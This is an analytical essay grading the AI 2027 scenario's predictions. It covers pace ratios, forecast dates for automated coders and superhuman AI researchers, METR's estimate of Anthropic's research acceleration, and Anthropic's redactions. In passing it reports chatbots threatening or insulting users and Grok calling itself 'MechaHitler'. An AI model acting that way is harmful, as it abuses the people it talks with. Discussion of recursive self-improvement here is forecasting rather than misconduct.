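The authors went through the scenario passage by passage and wrote a short verdict on each claim that had no number. They judged it correct that in mid-2025 companies would advertise AI agents as personal assistants that can order a burrito, but few people would use them. OpenAI released its ChatGPT agent that July with an animation of it booking a trip, and the agent attracted few users. They also judged that coding agents had begun to change programmers' work, though people seldom gave them instructions through workplace chat programs, which is how people use them in the scenario.

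Some verdicts were less favourable. In the scenario the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, while the authors thought the real lead was two months at most. They had also predicted that there would be no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, when chatbots threatened or insulted users without encouragement, but in July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". The authors were unsure whether this counted against the prediction, since users had prompted some of the behaviour.

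These verdicts are less informative than the ratios because many of the claims were easy or vague. The authors admit that their description of how companies train AI to follow written rules was already true when they published it. One reader gave them only a B or B-minus for the claim that companies "frequently" update their models, because the scenario doesn't specify how often. Another reader, commenting on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, pointed out that nobody can yet grade claims about an AI's alignment the way they can grade a benchmark score.

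In July 2026 the team added a note to the post giving a preliminary overall pace of 75%. In the August update, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures they used and how they averaged them. They thought the early-2026 chapter, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, and the mid-2026 chapter, "China Wakes Up", less so, because China did not appear to have merged its AI projects or made acquiring computing power a national priority. They also doubted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the security level of the story's leading company, because neither was secure against AI agents.

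One smaller prediction shows how loose such verdicts can be. In the scenario, China's best models are about six months behind America's. The AI Futures Project called this basically right, citing a gap of about seven months on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. The version of the update on the forum LessWrong also calls the prediction basically right, but gives the gap on the same index as about four months.

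### From a pace to a date

The team converts a pace into a date for the automated coder (AC) with a simple formula:

AC date = 2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / pace ratio

Here 2025.25 is the start of April 2025, when the scenario came out, and 2027 is the start of January 2027, when the AC arrives in the story 1.75 years later. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the same progress takes 1.75/0.75, or about 2.33 years, which puts the AC at the start of August 2027. Kokotajlo calls this mid-2027. He also considers a pace of 60%, which gives early 2028. The next table applies the formula to these and other ratios.

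| Pace ratio | Source of the ratio | Date for the AC |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Time horizon alone, February 2026 | December 2026 |
| 0.90 | Top of the August range | March 2027 |
| 0.75 | Kokotajlo's main estimate in August | August 2027 |
| 0.70 | Bottom of the August range | October 2027 |
| 0.65 | Overall result in February | December 2027 |
| 0.60 | Kokotajlo's slower case | March 2028 |
| 0.17 | Research speed-up alone, February 2026 | July 2035 |

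The last row exaggerates the delay for the reason Kokotajlo gave. If the speed-up at the end of 2025 was only as large as the authors had believed it to be in April, AI was eight or nine months behind on this measure. If it kept pace with the scenario from then on, the AC would arrive around September 2027.

The formula assumes that the pace stays constant. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the world had covered just over 12 months of the story by mid-August 2026, with almost nine months of it to go. If progress then sped up to the scenario's full pace, the AC would arrive in May 2027. If it slowed to half that pace, the AC would arrive in January 2028.

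In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence during 2027. At a steady 65% of the scenario's pace, this would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In February, however, the authors expected the pace to slow because computing power for training and the number of human researchers would grow more slowly than before. Their model, which allowed for this, put the same events between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The August formula makes no such allowance.

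Kokotajlo gave the pace method little weight of its own. He moved his AC forecast one month earlier because of it, and noted that its result was close to those of his other methods. That agreement is weak support, because the January 2027 date in the formula comes from his own view in 2024. If he had then expected the AC in January 2032 and written the same scenario for 2025 and 2026, he would have measured the same 75% pace, and the formula would have given April 2034.

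### How the choice of measures affects the result

Part of the rise from 65% in February to 70–90% in August came from a change in what the team counted. By August it had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the one for SWE-bench Verified, because they were old, and had also dropped the late-2025 predictions about computing power. It is reasonable to prefer recent evidence, but removing one of the lowest ratios raises the average even if AI progresses no faster. Readers therefore cannot work out from the two overall figures how much progress sped up in between.

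Revenue and valuation did catch up. By spring 2026 Lifland thought valuations were about on trend, close to the $1 trillion that the scenario gives for April. In September 2026 Anthropic was earning about $65 billion a year, according to Todd, while the leading company in the scenario earns $38 billion that month and $55 billion by the end of the year. Real revenue thus took about 17 or 18 months to pass a level that the scenario reaches in 21, so its pace was roughly 1.2 times the scenario's or more.

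The August grading also included a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI, and this was the authors' biggest error. They felt that AI had become much more prominent over the year, but the survey showed no increase. A commenter trusted the survey more because the authors mostly meet people who care about AI. One of the team conceded that readers with no other evidence should prefer the survey to the authors' impressions, but added that public attention may not belong in the average, since it does not make AI more capable. Without this measure, the team would have calculated a faster pace and an earlier date for the AC.

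That argument is right if the purpose is to date the AC, but it applies to other measures too. A company's valuation depends on what investors expect, and revenue depends partly on prices. Kokotajlo defends revenue as a measure closely related to what AI can do in the real world. Second Thoughts agrees that revenue is remarkably high for such a young technology, but finds it low for AI as powerful as the benchmark scores imply. On this view, revenue could be ahead of the scenario while AI remained much less useful than its test scores suggest.

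The measures also share causes. More spending on data centres lets companies train better models, which raise benchmark scores and attract customers, whose payments support higher valuations. If investment in AI had slowed in 2025, most of the ratios would probably have fallen together. The fifteen predictions therefore provide much less evidence than fifteen unrelated ones would.

Averaging can hide an error in the most important measure. A commenter on the grading post quotes Scott Alexander's review of an older AGI forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. She came close on how much companies would spend on computing power and how cheap it would become, so she more or less predicted the boom in data centres. But she relied mainly on a study of a single easy task, rounded its rate down, and assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year. The true figure was about 200%, and this underestimate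 threw off her date more than any other mistake.

The authors graded themselves, so they could also choose measures and methods after seeing the results. They do not seem to have used this freedom to make the scenario look more accurate. In February they based their headline figure on the lower set of averages, and they kept the 17% for research speed-up though they considered it harsh. Still, another grader could have made quite different choices, especially about time horizons.

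### The limits of time horizons and benchmarks

*AI 2027* does not give a time horizon for each month, so the team took its comparison from the timelines model that accompanied the scenario. They chose a typical simulated run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Adjusted for a new version of METR's tests, AI's real 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of that run. But the graph the team originally published contained an error and showed a steeper curve. Real growth was only 0.66 times the pace of that curve.

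The choice matters even more for later dates. The run that the team used reaches an 80% time horizon of 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. The path that the team drew to the same dates with its newer model reaches 2,000 hours, or about a year of work, by then. If AI matched the first curve in December 2026, its time horizon would be about 17 times shorter than the second curve's.

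Even the lower curve requires a sudden acceleration. According to Todd, the real 80% horizon reached three hours in April 2026. Reaching 120 hours by the end of the year would take more than five doublings, or one about every month and a half, whereas METR's recent measurements imply a doubling time of three to four months. A pace of 1.04 in February is therefore a poor guide to the pace by December, because the model's curve steepens sharply in between.

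The scenario's pace will be hard to check because METR is running out of sufficiently difficult tasks. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons, at a 50% success rate, of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. A correction two months later lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, METR could say only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. METR would need to add much longer tasks to confirm a horizon of three working weeks.

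Scores on ordinary benchmarks cannot exceed 100%, which can hide fast progress. If scores on SWE-bench Verified had risen twice as fast as the authors predicted, they would have reached 98% by mid-2025, and three times as fast would have required 111%. Equal gains in points may also represent very different amounts of progress. Todd says his own forecasts were too low partly because he had not fully appreciated this. On his account, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

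### Checks by other people

*Checking in on AI-2027*, written in October 2025, reached a more favourable verdict than the scenario's authors did. It treated the mid-2025 benchmark predictions as predictions for August and concluded that AI had met them about a month late. At the end of September, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% on SWE-bench Verified, against a predicted 85%, and 62% on a version of OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks, against a predicted 65%. A few days later, a system built on GPT-5 scored 70% on OSWorld, about as well as a skilled person.

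Commenters disputed both comparisons. The 82% came from letting the model make several attempts and choosing among them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already scored 70.3% by the same method, so scores had risen by 12 points in six months. One commenter took the prediction to be a rise of 15 points in five months, so the actual pace was two points a month instead of three, a ratio of 0.67. The authors' 74.5% for Claude Opus 4.1 appears to exclude such repeated attempts, since the October post credits the same model with 80%. Progress on a single benchmark can therefore be 0.19 or 0.67 of the predicted pace, depending on which attempts and dates one counts.

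The OSWorld prediction referred to the original version of the test, while the new scores came from a corrected one. It is unclear which version is easier. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to 36% on the corrected version, but OpenAI's Operator fell from 38% to 31%.

The check's author accepted that progress might be 25% slower than in the scenario, since five months had passed instead of four. At that rate, events the scenario places in January 2027 would happen around June. This is close to the date the authors later calculated, but it depends on two benchmarks and on whether "August" means the start or the end of the month, which is disputed.

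A broader check, *AI 2027 Tracker*, followed 53 predictions during the scenario's first year. In April 2026 it counted 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule and ten as on track, just over half in total. Computing power and benchmark scores were mostly behind the scenario's pace, while risks to safety and security had appeared earlier than predicted. For example, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities on its own. In the scenario, an AI called Agent-2 has this ability in early 2027.

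The tracker's author concluded that risks were arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. But finding vulnerabilities is itself a capability, so AI may simply have improved faster at hacking than at the benchmark tasks. Either way, an average pace hides the fact that some developments came faster than others, which matters to anyone preparing for a particular danger.

Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, offers a longer test because he made some of its predictions years ahead. The favourable grading in Astral Codex Ten was part of the launch of *AI 2027*, and one of his co-authors on that project wrote it. Kokotajlo expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy in 2025, about four years after he wrote, but it did so in late 2022. Progress on that one event was therefore roughly three times as fast as in his scenario. He has since acknowledged that AI propaganda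 was less effective than he had feared.

This record is better evidence of Kokotajlo's foresight than the grading of 2025, because few people in 2021 had described the coming years of AI in such detail, while many could guess in April 2025 what AI agents would be like that summer. But the 2021 scenario covers only the years up to 2026, so its success does not directly test his account of what happens when AI automates AI research.

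### The disagreement about 2027

Most critics of *AI 2027* do not object to its account of 2025. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* doubted that even a hardcore sceptic would have predicted the middle of that year much less accurately than *AI 2027* did. Another said that their expectations differed significantly from the scenario only from the start of 2027, when, by their reading, Agent-2 can do AI research without human help. They saw this as a jump rather than an extension of existing trends.

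If two forecasters give the early events similar probabilities, those events provide little evidence about which forecaster is right about the later ones. For example, suppose a believer in the scenario gave its version of 2025 a 70% chance of being roughly right, and a sceptic gave it 60%. If 2025 did turn out that way, the result would favour the believer by only 1.17 to 1. Someone who had thought the believer 20% likely to be right about 2027 would raise that to 23%.

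A reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories. In the first, AI improves gradually until early 2027, and in the second, it suddenly takes over most white-collar work. The reader thought that *AI 2027* had not explained how AI would get past the many awkward parts of people's jobs, and that success in the first story did not make the second more likely. The last claim goes a little too far, because a stall in 2025 would have been a reason to reconsider the scenario. Steady progress is therefore some evidence for the second story, though far weaker than the evidence a stall would have provided against it.

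Forecasters can also agree on benchmark scores and disagree about what the scores mean. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that a person may expect scores to rise quickly but AGI to arrive late, because they consider benchmarks a poor guide to AGI. It describes this as a crucial difference between Lifland and the AI company Mechanize. When scores rise as both sides predicted, neither has much reason to change its AGI forecast.

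Progress might also depend on thresholds, which a steady pace ratio cannot represent. If AI must reach a certain level before it can speed up its own development, a small shortfall could delay that acceleration by much more than the ratio implies. *Checking in on AI-2027* raises this possibility but says it probably would not matter much, since AI gives research only a modest boost in the scenario until 2026.

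Second Thoughts argued that people who expect an explosion in AI progress and people who expect a slower, more complicated course make similar predictions until AI is close to AGI. It originally said that the two views "do not diverge" before then. Lifland objected that useful evidence should appear earlier, though people would need to look for it carefully, and the revised text says that they do not diverge *much*. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo had themselves guessed that it would be hard to be highly confident by the end of 2026 whether the takeoff would begin in 2027.

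The measure most relevant to this disagreement is how much AI speeds up AI research, which is also among the hardest to observe. In early 2026 Anthropic's technical staff reported a median coding speed-up of 2 times. The forecasting team thought this meant much less than 2 times for software research as a whole, because researchers still have to wait for computing power. Individual estimates in a later Anthropic survey ranged from 30% to 700%, according to a commenter on the grading post. METR's November estimate of progress at Anthropic, which drew on evidence from inside the company, changed the team's forecast more than any of these pace ratios had.

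## Research speed-up as an early test of the date

The later dates in *AI 2027* depend on how much AI speeds up AI research. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence within 2027, faster than human researchers could manage at their usual pace. As an invented example, a step between milestones that takes 24 months at the usual pace would take about 14 months with a steady speed-up of 1.7 times. It would take just over eight months if the speed-up started at 1.7 times and doubled every six months.

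On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, and five days later the AI Futures Project moved its forecasts back to 2027, largely because of that estimate.

### Why more code is not the same as faster research

Research speed-up is how many times faster AI improves than it would if researchers worked without AI. Other figures for AI's role at Anthropic are much larger or measure something else.

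| Measure | Figure for Anthropic | Why it is not the research speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code that Claude writes | Over 80% in May 2026 | People still decide what to build and check the result |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times as much as in earlier years | More code may not mean more useful code |
| Staff estimates of their own productivity | About 12 times in October 2026 | They are quick guesses about individual work |
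| Pace at which Anthropic's models improve | About 2 times the earlier pace | Some of the increase has causes other than AI |

The first figure is Anthropic's own claim, and Tom's Hardware points out that nobody has audited it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the eightfold increase in code "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line of code is as good as it was before 2025, the increase still implies that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree, and the assumption about quality is hard to check from outside the company.

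Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold productivity gain as AI helping as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. Its author considered a gain that large very unlikely at Anthropic.

Even if staff really became four times as productive, AI progress would speed up by less than four times, because experiments need computing power, and faster employees don't create more of it. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed in April 2025 that half of AI progress comes from algorithms and half from computing power. On that assumption, algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. If doubling staff productivity makes algorithms improve only 1.4 times as fast (an invented but plausible figure), staff would have to be slightly more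 than six times as productive to reach that rate. Lifland and colleagues stress that a 1.7-fold speed-up of progress is therefore much more significant than a 1.7-fold gain in staff productivity.

### METR's study at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses whether Anthropic's progress has accelerated and how much of any acceleration is due to AI. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

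METR's researchers interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and headcount, internal surveys, and the company's own analyses of how much AI was helping. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Zvi quotes METR's list at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors.)

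The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR fitted one growth rate to the scores before October 2025 and another to the scores since. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. At the later rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier rate.

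That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one method. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. Including models from every developer gave 1.4 times. METR suggests that this figure is lower either because Anthropic's early scores may have understated its models' ability, which would make the later growth look too fast, or because its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

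The result also depends on models the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three of them, which finished training between July and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had already reported a 1.7-fold acceleration when it released Claude Haiku 5.5, and that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer unreleased models. Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress.

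Most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025. They were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. They guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably played a large part when it began in late 2025.

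The 80% is the least certain number in the study. Staff surveys could support it, but METR has long distrusted them. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. The twelvefold figure in the table comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat program, and METR regards it as very weak evidence. The figure is about twice what staff had reported a few months before with Mythos 5. That increase may be more informative than the figure itself, unless staff had also become more enthusiastic.

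### From twofold to 1.7 times

The AI Futures Project needed to know how much of the speed-up came from AI, since only that part should grow as AI improves. Its figure of 1.7 times fits METR's numbers if separate causes multiply. Splitting a twofold acceleration so that AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale gives:

part due to AI = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74

part due to everything else = 2^0.2 ≈ 1.15

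The two parts multiply to 2. A simpler reading of "80%" would give AI four-fifths of the extra speed, making its part 1.8 times, or 1.72 times using the measured total of 1.9 instead of the rounded 2. The choice of formula matters little compared with METR's uncertainty about the total, as the next table shows. The table uses the logarithmic split throughout, and the half-and-half rule from April 2025 for the last column.

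| Total acceleration | Source of the figure | Part due to AI | How much faster algorithms would have to improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 1.23 times | 1.5 times |
| 1.4 times | All developers' models | 1.31 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.9 times | Anthropic's models | 1.67 times | 2.3 times |
| 2 times | METR's overall judgement | 1.74 times | 2.5 times |
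| 3 times | High figure that would not surprise METR | 2.41 times | 3.8 times |

In *AI 2027*, AI makes algorithms improve 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. METR's overall judgement therefore puts Anthropic ahead of the scenario with nearly two months to spare, but the first two rows put it behind. Anthropic is ahead if its total acceleration is more than about 1.6 times, a figure well inside the range that METR considers possible.

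Lifland and colleagues calculate that a 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of the scenario, which implies that the scenario reaches this level around April 2027. They present this result as conditional on METR's estimates being right, a condition that is easy to omit when repeating the five months as a measurement.

It is also a large change from the team's February grading, which put research speed-up at the end of 2025 only at the level the authors had assumed for April 2025. To reach the scenario's April 2027 level by November 2026, research speed-up would have had to make about 24 months of the scenario's progress in just over ten months. Research may have accelerated that sharply, but part of the jump may come from the change of method. The February figure was the authors' own estimate, influenced by a study of programmers, while the November figure came from benchmark growth inside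 one company.

### The November forecasts

In their forecast of 10 November, Lifland and colleagues focused on the superhuman AI researcher (SAR). They all expected it to arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

If "likely" means more than 50%, then 2027 is each author's most likely year for an SAR, since no other year can have as much probability. Each author's median also falls in 2027, so the most likely year and the median year, which readers confused for a year and a half, are now the same, at least for this milestone.

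The authors' estimates of the chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. The lowest estimate puts the median arrival date after 2027, and the highest puts it in 2027 or earlier. So the authors agree on the year for automated research but not on whether AGI, as they define it, will probably follow before that year ends.

The team used several methods, some of them very simple.

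| Method | Date for an SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity that Anthropic's staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's own figures for how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra point on the capabilities index speeds up software research | July or December 2027 |
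| Use a small model of runaway software progress by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

Most of these extrapolations ignore the extra acceleration that further automation would bring, which the authors give as a reason to expect earlier dates. But staff may exaggerate their productivity. Davidson's model applies only if software improvements alone can sustain runaway progress, which is one of the main points of disagreement.

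The method in the last row, which gives the earliest date, updates the old model in the standard way, by discarding simulated runs that don't match the new evidence. But even Kokotajlo's version gave a speed-up this large less than a 4% chance, so the result comes from a small group of unusual runs. If the model was wrong about something other than its inputs, those runs may also be wrong about the future.

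One specific reason to doubt them is that in the typical surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026, whereas Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting people and seldom by making contributions on its own. METR did see signs that AI's own contributions would soon play a larger role. The straight-line method usually starts from a lower level of research taste, and its dates are five to seven months later. Requiring the runs to match a second estimate, a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026, also makes the date later, because most of the unusual runs had been accelerating faster than that.

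Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned of possible modelling errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would undermine their main conclusions. They also looked into why their August model's predictions had been so far off, but couldn't reach strong conclusions.

### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's findings depended on the missing parts, but METR kept only the right to disclose whether they did and that material had been removed.

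Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the company in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He agreed that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised Anthropic's own analysis "in the coming weeks".

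That is a reasonable argument for withholding the methods behind the speed-up. It is a less convincing argument for withholding all evidence of the speed-up's size, though the two may be hard to separate. The author Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that says AI may soon double its pace of progress. Zvi would like Congress to subpoena the full report.

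*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, by Chan and Huamani for the Associated Press, reported that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that same month. This may also have given the company a reason to exaggerate its speed-up, since investors might like a company whose research is accelerating. But METR reached its own judgement, and in August Anthropic had publicly claimed a smaller speed-up than its private analysis suggested.

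Zvi thinks METR is implying that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the public one. But METR says much of the hidden evidence can be interpreted in several ways, and that neither its researchers nor Anthropic's are sure how to put it together. Outsiders can't check the estimate because of the redactions, but the answer might still be unclear if everything were published.

### Anthropic's own estimate

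Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report said that AI was significantly speeding up the company's research but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) notes that Anthropic had become less confident of this, because its most concrete tests had begun to reach their maximum scores and no longer registered improvements.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version of the report was just below two, and Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

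The line matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration".

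Anthropic's figure of "less than two" in August and METR's figure of "two" in November can both be right, because they measure different things. Anthropic compared its research with what it could do *without AI*, while METR compared the pace of progress with an earlier period and included every cause. If AI accounts for about 1.7 of METR's twofold increase, AI's contribution is still less than two.

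Staff were already using AI in the earlier period, which complicates this slightly. If AI made progress 1.1 times as fast then, to take an invented figure, the speed-up compared with having no AI at all would be 1.7 × 1.1, or about 1.9, which is very close to the private estimate.

### Tests with clear answers and work without them

AECI consists of well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. METR warns that acceleration on these tasks may overstate acceleration on messier work, where it isn't obvious what a good result would be. An AI company can train models on whatever a program can grade, so it might double its progress on tests without doubling its progress on judgement. METR also lists reasons it could have underestimated the acceleration, including the possibility that further automation will make research even faster.

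Naam's criticism, published in November, is about the messier work. He used data that OpenAI and Google had released on how often their AI succeeds at real internal research tasks. At an 80% success rate, Google's AI could handle tasks that take a person about nine minutes, and OpenAI's could handle tasks that take about 16 minutes. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

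These lengths are far shorter than the charts suggest. Naam estimated time horizons from scores on Epoch's index, using a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with every five points. His estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times for Google. The original *AI 2027* forecast was more than 100 times too long. People had expected a gap, but a smaller one. They expected it because an expert may finish a task in a tenth of the time METR's testers needed.

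If the starting level were the only error, the 33-fold shortfall would mean a delay of about 20 months, or about five doublings at four months each. Naam's more worrying claim for the forecasters is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the horizon on the charts.

AI with a short time horizon can still speed up research a lot if people supervise it. Suppose a researcher's work consists of 15-minute tasks, AI succeeds at 80% of them, and it takes five minutes to give the AI a task and check the result. The researcher spends five minutes on every task and another 15 on the 20% that the AI fails, for an average of eight minutes. That is nearly twice as fast as working alone, even though the AI can't be trusted with longer tasks. Real research doesn't divide so neatly, but AI at Anthropic seems to help mostly in this way.

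Naam's data are therefore only weak evidence against METR's twofold estimate, especially since they come from other companies. They are stronger evidence against inferring an SAR in 2027 from a 1.7-fold speed-up. An AI that needs someone to check its work every 15 minutes is far from being an SAR. Its assistance could make research much faster without bringing full automation equally close.

Naam also questions the cause of the acceleration. He argues that much of Anthropic's public progress came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but leave AI's share open. METR ruled out one such input, faster growth in training compute, but companies can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. If AI caused 40% of a twofold acceleration instead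 of 80%, AI alone would have sped up progress by a factor of 2^0.4, or about 1.3, and Anthropic would again be behind the scenario.

### How other forecasters reacted

Several people found other evidence that pointed the same way. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. His forecast agrees with one of the team's methods because both use the same data, so it isn't independent support.

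Others had expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, whose arguments had moved Kokotajlo's date in 2025, had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026, and METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Zvi was surprised that they were surprised, because Anthropic had reported a speed-up of at least 1.5 times when it released Claude Opus 5.5 six weeks earlier. He changed his own views only slightly.

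Zvi thinks a simple extrapolation suggests that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away, but he adds that the estimates could be wrong or research could hit a bottleneck. METR, whose analysis Anthropic redacted, found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident of this because its understanding had changed several times during the work.

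### Behind on benchmarks, ahead on speed-up

By the team's August count, AI had moved through the scenario at 70–90% of its pace, yet in November the team put research speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. These findings are compatible because benchmark scores measure how far AI has come, while research speed-up measures how fast it is moving now. AI can be advancing faster than the scenario requires and still be behind schedule because of slower progress earlier.

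In the scenario, however, AI speeds up research because it has become more capable, and the models behind the forecast calculate one from the other. If AI is less capable than in the scenario but speeds up research more, the models have the relationship between capability and research speed-up wrong.

In its December 2025 model, the team lowered its estimate of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. METR's estimate suggests that the team lowered it too far.

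The forecast date depends on why AI helps more than the model predicted. AI may be further along than benchmarks and time horizons indicate, in which case later milestones should also come sooner, and an SAR in 2027 is a natural conclusion. Or AI may have become very useful as an assistant before it could do much alone. In that case, the easier parts of research would have sped up first, and choosing what to study would still be hard to automate. Progress would be faster than in the past, but it would not necessarily keep accelerating until people were no longer needed.

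METR's interviews and Naam's figures fit the second possibility somewhat better. However, METR looked for an approaching limit and didn't see one, which favors the first. The two possibilities should become easier to tell apart during 2027 if companies publish how much research their AI completes without help. If Anthropic were still improving its models at twice the old rate that autumn, but people were choosing nearly all the experiments, the case for AI as a powerful assistant would be much stronger.
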